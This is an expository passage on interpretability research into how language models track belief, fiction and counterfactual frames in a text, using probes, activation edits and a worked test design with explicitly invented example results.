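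The formula needs an adjustment when a text contradicts itself. Conan Doyle put Watson's only wound in his shoulder in one story and in his leg in another, so no situation fits both. Lewis came to prefer saying that each location is true in the stories but their combination is not. A predictor can get a similar result by allowing for the writer's mistakes. It would then divide the probability between a shoulder wound and a leg wound, and give almost none to Watson having both.

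### Naming a colour and fixing a colour

A probe that must output a single colour describes such a state poorly. Before the fire engine sentence, its best output is "white", which is wrong in 60% of the situations that fit the text. It would give the same output if the text had stated that the cup was white, although the two states should lead to different predictions.

A probe that outputs probabilities is better but can still mislead. If an experimenter trains it only on texts that state the colour, an output of 40% for white could mean either that the model gives white a 40% chance or that the probe reads the activations badly. To tell which, the experimenter needs to know what the probabilities should be.

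No probe can do better than the text allows. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, derive a limit on how often any decoder can recover what a speaker means from an utterance alone. Let M be the intended meaning, U the utterance, and H(M | U) the uncertainty about the meaning that remains after the utterance, in bits. If there are n possible meanings, the probability p of decoding the right one satisfies

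p ≤ 1 − [H(M | U) − H₂(p)] / log₂(n − 1)

where H₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). In the cup example, with the colour as the meaning, the uncertainty is 1.90 bits before the fire engine sentence, and the formula gives a ceiling of about 0.42. The best guess, white, is right with probability 0.40. After the sentence, the uncertainty is 0.57 bits, the ceiling is about 0.91, and the best guess is right with probability 0.90. The limit applies even to a perfect network trained on unlimited text.

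The remaining uncertainty has two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

Here C is the context. The first part is the ambiguity that remains even in context, and the second is the ambiguity that the context would resolve. One of their tests used Mandarin, in which speakers can leave out a pronoun that the listener can infer. The researchers tried to decode the intended pronoun from the activations of six models, using about 905,000 short lines of television subtitles, a fifth of them with the pronoun missing. The estimated ceiling was 0.94. A simple rule that copies the pronoun if there is one and otherwise guesses "I" scored 0.85, and none of the models did much better.

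The paper's title is broader than this result. The paper defines context to include the earlier conversation, but the models received each line without it, so a model given the whole scene has more information. A low ceiling also doesn't mean the model's representation is faulty, because a model that gives white a probability of 0.40 may already have extracted everything the text reveals about the cup.

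Changing a model's record of a cup's colour to yellow replaces a value if the text said the cup was red, but adds one if the text never gave the colour. In the second case, the edit raises the probability of yellow from 0.15 to 1, which adds log₂(1/0.15) ≈ 2.7 bits of information, just as the sentence "The cup was yellow" would. If the model then answers "yellow", this shows that it can take in a colour at that point, but not that it had already stored one there.

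The edit should also change other details in the scene. Suppose the text includes the sentence about the fire engine, and the experimenter makes the cup yellow. If the model has added the yellow cup to its picture of the scene, it should describe the fire engine as yellow too.

### Distributions inside networks

Adam Shai and colleagues found early evidence in 2024 that networks can represent such probabilities. They trained small transformers to predict symbols generated by a process with a few hidden states. After each symbol, an observer who knows the process can calculate the probability of every hidden state. For one process with three states, these probabilities form a fractal pattern when plotted in a triangle. A linear map from the network's activations reproduced the pattern, although they had trained the network only to predict the next symbol.

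Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, looked for something similar in Llama-3.2-1B, a model trained on ordinary text. They gave it lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve). After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution that had produced the list. Activations for lists with different averages lay along a smooth curve. The researchers trained a probe to separate two neighbouring averages, and it became less accurate as they tested it further away along the curve.

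The curve causes problems for steering in a straight line. The researchers took the average activations for lists centred on 300 and on 700, both with a standard deviation of 100, and pushed the activations for 300 straight towards those for 700. When the average of the model's predictions reached 500, the predictions were much too spread out. The straight path leaves the curve, as a straight line between two points on a circle leaves the circle. Moving the activations along the curve instead shifted the average while keeping the spread close to 100.

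If a model represents the cup's colour like this, moving that representation in a straight line from white towards red could also change how certain the model is. An experimenter who checked only the most likely answer would miss that change. But the researchers limit their findings to numerical tasks, and colour words don't obviously lie on a continuous scale as numbers do.

The smooth curve may also have little to do with doubt about the situation. After a few hundred numbers from a fixed distribution, the average and spread are nearly certain and only the next draw is unpredictable, just as someone who knows a die is fair still can't predict the next roll. The second experiment is closer to the case of the cup, because the researchers changed the source's average from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The model's average prediction caught up quickly, but its predictions stayed too spread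 out for about 300 tokens, as one would expect if it was unsure what the new numbers meant.

*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines a user's unstated flight preferences. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user then reveals which flight is best for them. An ideal assistant would assign a probability to every possible set of preferences and update those probabilities after each choice.

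The researchers compared two versions of Gemma-2 9B, one fine-tuned on the ideal assistant's recommendations and the other on the flight that the user actually preferred. The first agreed with the ideal assistant 84% of the time and the second 69%, compared with 33% for guessing.

Because the ideal assistant's probabilities are known, the researchers could train probes to predict the whole distribution instead of a single preference. The probabilities became decodable in the middle layers, from about 15 to 25 of 42, and the probes were more accurate on the version of the model trained on the ideal recommendations.

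To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers blended in the average activation for a strong preference, such as a strong dislike of high prices. An edit at one word and one layer had no effect, so they edited 33 consecutive positions across eight layers. In scoring, they gave equal weight to cases where the recommendation should change and cases where it should stay the same, so a model unaffected by the edit would score about 0.5. The version trained on ideal recommendations scored 0.77, and the other scored 0.52. Random edits of the same size barely changed the answers.

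In the upper layers, probes could still decode the user's preferences, but the edits no longer worked. The most likely explanation is that the model had already chosen a flight before those layers, just as the edit to the colour in Qwen2.5-3B may have come too late to change who received the object. An experimenter who picks a layer only because a probe works well there could choose one where the representation no longer affects the answer.

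Tsvilodub and colleagues also restricted the model's attention to test how it combines the evidence. Agreement with the ideal assistant fell from 84% to 68% when the model could only gather evidence from all the rounds at once, and to 56% when it could only pass an updated belief from round to round. The model therefore seems to rely more on collecting evidence when it needs it than on keeping a running belief, much like CodeLlama-13B with the boxes. But both restrictions lowered agreement, so neither strategy fully describes what the model does.

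### Leaving a detail open

A model doesn't always need to represent probabilities for an open detail. If a recipe would continue the same way with mango or papaya, the model can predict the rest well without distinguishing them. To study this, Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026), in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on recipes and children's stories in which one made-up word replaced two existing ones.

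Some of these words were ambiguous, such as "structalade", which stood for either "structure" or "marmalade". Others were general, such as "papango", which covered both mangoes and papayas. A reader has to decide which meaning of an ambiguous word the writer intended, but can understand "papango" without deciding which fruit it is.

The researchers then compared activations at the end of sentences such as "This is another papango, like the other one" with those at the end of versions that finish "like the other mango". They measured whether adding the specific word moved the activations towards those for the same sentence about a mango. For ambiguous words, the activations moved towards the intended meaning in the middle layers, but for general words they hardly moved.

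One interpretation is that the models resolve ambiguity but leave unspecified details open when they don't affect what comes next. Regneri and colleagues also suggest that mango and papaya were already so similar that any change may have been too small to detect. The experiment can't separate these explanations because, by design, the ambiguous words combined very dissimilar meanings and the general words combined very similar ones. A better test would use a general word that covers less similar things, in a text where the difference matters later, such as a recipe with a later step that depends on whether the fruit has a large stone.

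### When the premise contradicts what the model knows

Minimal departure requires a reader to change only what a story changes and keep the rest. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) tests whether models can do this when a premise conflicts with what they learned in training. One example is the question of which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. To give the intended answer, Italy, a model must set aside where Paris really is but remember that the tower is in Paris.

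Their main tests on GPT-4o and GPT-5 used yes-or-no questions about causes, where guessing gives 50%.

| Premise | Example | Accuracy without fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with what the model knows | Excessive rain causes flooding. Does it cause damage to infrastructure? | 90% or more |
| Adds something new | Excessive rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | 60–75% |
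| Contradicts what the model knows | Excessive rain makes deserts expand. Does it promote the growth of cacti? | about 50% |

The researchers conclude that models often fall back on stored knowledge, much as they give a cup's real colour when a question doesn't specify a frame. But some of the errors may come from the questions. On Lewis's account, the answer depends on which world is closest, and the premise alone doesn't settle that. If excessive rain made deserts expand, it might still drown the cacti. If Paris were in Italy, the closest world could be one where the border lies further north, or one where Italians founded a city called Paris and the French built the Eiffel Tower somewhere else. This ambiguity explains less of the poor result for new information, since the example about Timmy doesn't require a model to give up a well-known fact.

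Yamin and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on a set of invented facts, then fine-tuned them on questions with counterfactual premises. The networks learned to repeat whatever the premise mentioned, and never did well when the premise was irrelevant to the question. When the researchers instead mixed the counterfactual questions into the original training, accuracy approached 100% even on the hardest type of question. The same kind of network could therefore learn when to apply a premise and when to ignore it, so the failure after fine-tuning came from how the networks were trained.

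## Designing a causal test when a text describes several situations

Most of the interventions on beliefs, paintings and hypotheticals used templates with one object, two colours and a phrase stating where each colour holds. Ordinary prose mixes more frames than that and leaves more out. Suppose an experimenter wants to test a model on this passage:

> Before the walk, Ruth filled her father's old flask with tea. Owen was upstairs looking for his boots, and when he saw the flask on the table he assumed she had made coffee. Years ago the flask had been a prop in a war film, where a nurse carries soup in it across a frozen lake. Sam was coming too. He hadn't drunk alcohol for nine years. They set off at ten.

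The flask holds tea according to the narrator, coffee according to Owen and soup in the film, and its colour is open. A complete test has six steps:

1. List the frames and who vouches for each claim.
2. Mark each detail as stated, implied, filled in by default or open.
3. Write one question per frame, and one whose answer depends on the drink without naming it.
4. Keep only passages where the unedited model answers correctly in every frame.
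5. Choose where to edit the activations and which text to copy from.
6. Write down what each hypothesis predicts.

One passage isn't enough, so the experimenter would write a few hundred of this kind, with different people, objects and contents.

### Who vouches for what

Linguists already annotate texts for who is committed to which claim. Murzaku and Rambow (2025), in *Zero-Shot Belief*, give the example "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers". The writer vouches only for the company having said this, so the phasing out is true for the company and unknown for the writer. The claim about Owen's coffee is similar, except that the narrator has ruled it out.

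| Detail | Frame | Who vouches for it | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flask holds tea | reality | the narrator | stated |
| The flask holds coffee | Owen's belief | Owen, as the narrator reports | stated |
| The flask holds soup | the film | the narrator, but only about the film | stated |
| Owen is wrong | reality | nobody directly, but it follows | implied |
| The tea is hot | reality | nobody; readers assume it | default |
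| The flask's colour | reality | nobody | open |

Annotators won't agree on everything. For example, they may disagree about whether the flask ever really contained soup. The nurse is fictional, but the flask was on a real film set, where it may have held soup, water or nothing. One annotator might reasonably call the soup a default, while another might call it open.

The experimenter can use the procedure of *VariErr NLI* (2024) to tell such cases from slips. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. In a second round, they judged whether each pairing of label and explanation was valid. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), a statistical analysis of judgments like these, found that disagreement came largely from stable differences between annotators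 and that certain pairs of people consistently agreed or differed, patterns that averaging over annotators would hide.

Details that the text simply leaves out should be the easy cases. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) sorted annotators' explanations into eight categories, and the most common was that the text doesn't mention something. Agreement in that category was about 90%, compared with about 75% for explanations that depended on what words mean or what a writer would normally imply. Defaults such as the hot tea are probably among the harder cases.

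Disagreement can persist even when annotators have the missing information. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026, *In the Eye of the Beholder*) studied 225 sentence pairs in which the second sentence had originally been labelled as neither implied nor contradicted by the first. Five annotators judged each pair, then judged it again with a photograph in place of the first sentence. Disagreement fell for 63 pairs and rose for 85. Even when the annotators were split, their average confidence stayed above 4.6 on a six-point scale, so people can evidently be sure of incompatible readings. The experimenter should therefore write the frame questions about details on which annotators agree, and keep the full spread of answers for the rest.

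### Questions the unedited model can answer

The three frame questions are what is in the flask, what Owen thinks is in it, and what the nurse carries in it. The downstream question is whether Sam could drink from the flask and stay off alcohol. This question is needed because an edit can change the value a model reports without changing what the model infers from it. The answer is yes whether the drink is tea, coffee or soup, so confusing one frame with another won't change it. In half the passages the real drink should be alcoholic, so that a general preference for "yes" isn't mistaken for understanding.

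A causal test can show how a model keeps situations apart only if the model already does so before any edit. Steele and colleagues, who used a prompt about a painting of a photograph, required at least 80% accuracy on each situation before they examined the model's internals. Their first prompt failed this requirement, and they had to rewrite it.

Accuracy alone is a weak filter, because a model can score well by favouring answers that appear at a particular position in the text. Steele and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B what a character believed after seeing only one of two painters act. Without worked examples, the model reached 87% accuracy, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on which painter acted first. Each story about a flask therefore needs a second version that mentions the film or Owen's assumption earlier, and the model should pass both.

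The filter also limits what the results apply to. If a model passes the filter on only a third of the passages, those may be the ones with the most obvious wording. Larger models would pass it on more passages. GPT-4o, for example, made no errors distinguishing the real and painted values of eight objects. But researchers who can access a model only through an API can't edit its activations.

### What to copy, and where

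The donor text is the same passage with "whisky" in place of "tea". Whisky appears nowhere in the original, so the model's answer to "What is in the flask?" shows what the edit did. "Whisky" means the edit imported the donor's value, "coffee" or "soup" means it switched the model to another frame, and "tea" means it had no visible effect. If the donor text used "coffee" instead, an answer of "coffee" could mean either an imported value or a switch to Owen's belief.

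The experimenter should record probabilities as well as answers, since an edit might raise the probability of "whisky" from 1% to 30% without making it the top answer. In Steele and colleagues' experiments on belief and reality, the donor's colour never became the answer and its probability stayed below 8%, which makes it much less likely that the edits brought in the donor's colour without changing the answer.

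The place of the edit decides which hypotheses it can separate. As with the cup, changing the activations at "tea" before the model processes the rest of the passage can't tell a stored record from a lookup of the original word. Two complementary edits can:

- The record edit keeps the original activations up to and including "tea", and takes the activations for the rest of the passage from the whisky run, at every layer.
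- The source edit takes only the activations at "whisky" from the donor, puts them in place of those at "tea", and keeps everything after that word from the original run.

The model then processes the question as usual. Neither edit involves training, so neither can exaggerate an effect the way DAS can when it is trained to change the answer. DAS could later narrow down which part of the activations matters.

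Both edits create a state that no ordinary text would produce, with tea in one place and whisky in another. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their normal range. This can be harmless, but it can also activate normally dormant circuits and make a false hypothesis seem confirmed. A sham edit gives a partial check by creating the same sort of mismatch without changing the drink. Its donor text has "her mother's old flask" instead of "her father's". If the sham edit also disrupts the answers about the drink, the splicing itself is causing some of the disruption.

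### Predictions and an invented result

The filter in step 4 has ruled out the strict version of hypothesis A, in which the model stores a single drink. In the looser version, which is still possible, the model stores the real drink and represents the other two as corrections to it. The table gives the predictions for the record edit under the looser version of A, under B (one partial model per frame) and under C (no standing model).

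| Question | Before the edit | A: real value plus corrections | B: one partial model per frame | C: no standing model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is in the flask? | tea | whisky | whisky | tea |
| What does Owen think is in it? | coffee | coffee, but whisky becomes more likely | coffee | coffee |
| What does the nurse carry in it? | soup | soup, but whisky becomes more likely | soup | soup |
| Could Sam drink from it and stay off alcohol? | yes | no | no | yes |
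| What colour is the flask? | a guess | the same definite colour, however the question is worded | open, with the same spread of guesses | a guess that may vary with the wording |

The source edit reverses the first and fourth rows. C now predicts "whisky" and "no". A and B predict no change because, under both, the model relies on a record that the edit did not alter.

The experimenter should also decide beforehand how large a change counts as an effect. The effects of random directions varied widely in Steele and colleagues' steering experiments, so a single random edit is not a safe baseline.

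These invented results cover 200 passages where the real drink contains no alcohol. The first four rows give the share of passages in which the answer changed to the one that fits whisky. The last row gives the distance between the model's colour guesses before and after the edit, from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap).

| Question (invented results) | Record edit | Source edit | Sham edit |
|---|---|---|---|
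| What is in the flask? | 62% | 30% | 1% |
| What does Owen think is in it? | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| What does the nurse carry in it? | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| Could Sam drink from it and stay off alcohol? | 21% | 68% | 4% |
| What colour is the flask? | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The first row fits no pure hypothesis. The later words usually override "tea", so the model must have recorded something about the drink at those words, but in nearly a third of passages the original word decides the answer. The answers about Owen's belief and the film hardly change, which counts against A. This evidence would be weaker if the probability of "whisky" had risen noticeably in those two frames without whisky becoming the top answer.

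The fourth row shows the reverse pattern. When the model works out whether Sam can drink from the flask, it seems to use the original word, even in passages where it has just reported whisky. A bias towards "yes" can't explain the 21%, because the source edit produced "no" in 68% of the same passages. So this imaginary model would behave mostly as B predicts when it reports the drink and mostly as C predicts when it reasons about it. An experimenter who ran only the record edit and asked only the first question would have classified the model as a clear case of B.

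The next experiment would move the start of the record edit later in the passage, one sentence at a time. If the effect disappeared once the edit no longer included the full stop after "tea", the "record" would be little more than information stored next to the original word.

### Scoring a question with no right answer

The flask's colour needs a different kind of score. The experimenter can first ask whether the passage gives the colour, a question with a correct answer, and then ask for a guess. One way to score the guess is to list every acceptable colour and add up the probabilities the model gives them. This penalises absurd answers, but as *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) points out, reducing a set of answers to right or wrong hides how they are spread. A model that always guesses silver and one that varies its guesses sensibly would both get full marks.

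Comparing the model with people preserves the spread. Suppose 20 readers guess the colour, with these invented results:

| Colour | Readers | Model | A model that always guesses silver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Green | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Black | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Red | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |

The total variation distance between two distributions p and q is

½ Σ |p(colour) − q(colour)|

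It is 0.20 for the first model and 0.50 for the one that always guesses silver. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, recommend this measure and the difference in entropy, which shows whether a model is more or less decided than people. Here the readers' entropy is 1.74 bits and the first model's is 1.32, so the model is too decided.

Scoring against the majority answer would be misleading. Baan and colleagues considered an ideal classifier that reproduces people's answers exactly, including their disagreements. A standard calibration measure, which checks a model's confidence against the majority answer, gave this classifier an error of 0.25. RoBERTa, an ordinary language model, had an error of 0.14, so it looked better than the ideal classifier.

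A sample of 20 readers is also noisy. If the true proportions were those in the table, a model that matched them perfectly would still differ by about 0.14 from a typical sample of 20, and by about 0.06 from a typical sample of 100. The first model's distance of 0.20 is therefore only weak evidence of a mismatch. To set a realistic target for a model's distance, Baan and colleagues drew 20 of the 100 human votes on each item and measured how much they differed from the full set.

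A poor match with people doesn't show that the model has stored a colour, either. In *Predict the Next Word*, Ilia (2024) found that GPT-2, BLOOM and ChatGPT reproduced the variety of people's next-word guesses rather badly. Those guesses can vary widely. In an example from *Learning to vary* (2025), people continued "There are now rumblings that" with "are", "shake", "someone" and "tumble". For the causal test, the change caused by the edit matters more than the match. In the invented results, the record edit shifted the colour guesses by 0.05 and the sham edit by 0.04, so changing the drink had almost no effect beyond that of the sham edit.

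### What natural narration breaks

The flask passage still marks each frame with an explicit phrase, such as "he assumed" or "a war film, where". Some evidence suggests that small changes in wording don't matter. Steele and colleagues trained a router, the subspace that selects a frame, on sentences with "believes", and it also worked on sentences with "reckons" and "is convinced". But each of these verbs still explicitly indicates a belief, and the researchers leave fully natural text as an open problem.

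In free indirect speech, a narrator gives a character's thoughts without announcing them, as in "Owen came down with his boots. Good, she had made coffee." Nothing in the second sentence marks the claim about coffee as Owen's thought, so step 1, listing who vouches for what, fails. Wiebe, in *Tracking Point of View in Narrative*, explains that readers have to follow the point of view to separate characters' beliefs from the facts of the story, yet many sentences don't mark it. In *Says Who?* (Hicke, Feldkamp and colleagues, 2024), three trained annotators labeled the perspective of paragraphs from Stephen King novels. Their agreement was only 0.55 in the first round and 0.65 in the second, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The two main difficulties were thoughts written as narration and phrases like "Trisha could see", which might describe the scene or only her view of it. The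 annotators eventually agreed on a rule for both, but a rule only makes labels consistent and doesn't show how ordinary readers understand the sentence.

Irony mainly affects step 2. If the narrator remarks that Owen, observant as ever, poured himself some coffee, the narrator literally says that Owen is observant and that the drink is coffee, but means neither. A claim can therefore be stated without anyone vouching for it. The filter in step 4 makes this worse by discarding every passage where the model took the irony literally, since those passages would show how the model misreads irony.

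When a narrator is unreliable, the text has no trusted account of what really happened. Suppose Ruth tells the story herself: "I filled the flask with tea, I'm almost sure, though Owen swears he tasted coffee." In *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models*, Brei, Henry and colleagues (2025) distinguish several signs of unreliability, including hedges like Ruth's and contradiction by another character. They assume that a narrator is reliable until such a sign appears. Pairs of annotators with training in English literature agreed well on these signs (0.71 to 0.75 on a similar scale), so experts can often identify an unreliable narrator, but this doesn't establish what was in the flask. Step 4 fails because the reality question no longer has a single correct answer, so the experimenter has to score it like the question about the flask's colour.

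Quotation adds frames. If Owen says, "Ruth told me it was coffee," there are separate frames for what Owen says, what Ruth said according to him, and what she actually said. Step 3 needs a question for each, and few passages may pass step 4. On claims that a text attributes to someone other than its writer, the best model that Murzaku and Rambow tested scored 25.3 out of 100, and its most common error was naming the wrong source. The score probably understates current models' ability to identify who claims what, because it requires an exact match on the source, event and label under detailed annotation rules, and the models tested date from early 2025.

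Later retraction interferes with steps 5 and 6. Suppose that at the summit Ruth remembers pouring the tea away and filling the flask with water. The correct answer then changes partway through the text and no longer comes from "tea". The experimenter can use this by changing the model's record to whisky before the summit and letting the model read on. A model that updates its record should answer "water". If it still answers "whisky", the edit has probably bypassed the way the model normally revises its record.

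### Why not just observe behaviour?

Every result in the flask test is an answer the model gives, so one could ask whether the experimenter needs to edit activations at all. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that researchers who look for beliefs inside language models often work at the wrong level. Friedman and Duede would start from what a model does across varied conversations, instructions and tools. Their main worry about probes is that they can't distinguish believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as true for some practical purpose. We tell the two apart in people by observing whether the attitude changes when the stakes or the evidence change.

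They draw a parallel with neuroscience. When some electric fish meet, they adjust their electric fields to avoid jamming each other's sense of their surroundings. Researchers had mapped this response by applying signals to the whole fish. They realised that prey produce localised signals only after watching the fish hunt. When they applied signals of that kind, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

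The distinction between belief and acceptance matters a great deal for a model trained on documents about cakes baked at 450°F, but little for Ruth's flask, which nobody needs to believe in. Their criticism also applies more to probes than to interventions, which measure a change in behaviour.

Interventions are useful because hypotheses B and C can predict identical answers to every question about the unedited passage. Errors can sometimes distinguish such hypotheses, as when CodeLlama-13B lost track of an apple because the text had removed a different one. But step 4 keeps only passages that the model gets right, so there are no errors to examine. Varying the conversation would show how reliable the answers are, but probably not whether the model found "tea" in the first sentence or in a record it made later.

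Friedman and Duede are right that five questions asked immediately after a passage are a narrow sample of behaviour. They accept that behavioural findings may not carry over from one context to another, and the results of interventions may not either. Lampinen and colleagues found with Gemma that an edit's effect can even reverse later in a conversation. The experimenter could therefore repeat the flask test after several more turns, ask the model to continue the story, or have an agent pack Sam's bag.

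They also recommend severe tests, which a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail. The first question in the flask test is close to a severe test of C, which predicts "tea" after one edit and "whisky" after the other. The questions about Owen and the film test A much less severely, because A predicts only that "whisky" becomes more likely, and almost any small increase would fit that prediction. To make these tests severe, a defender of A would have to state in advance how large the increase should be.
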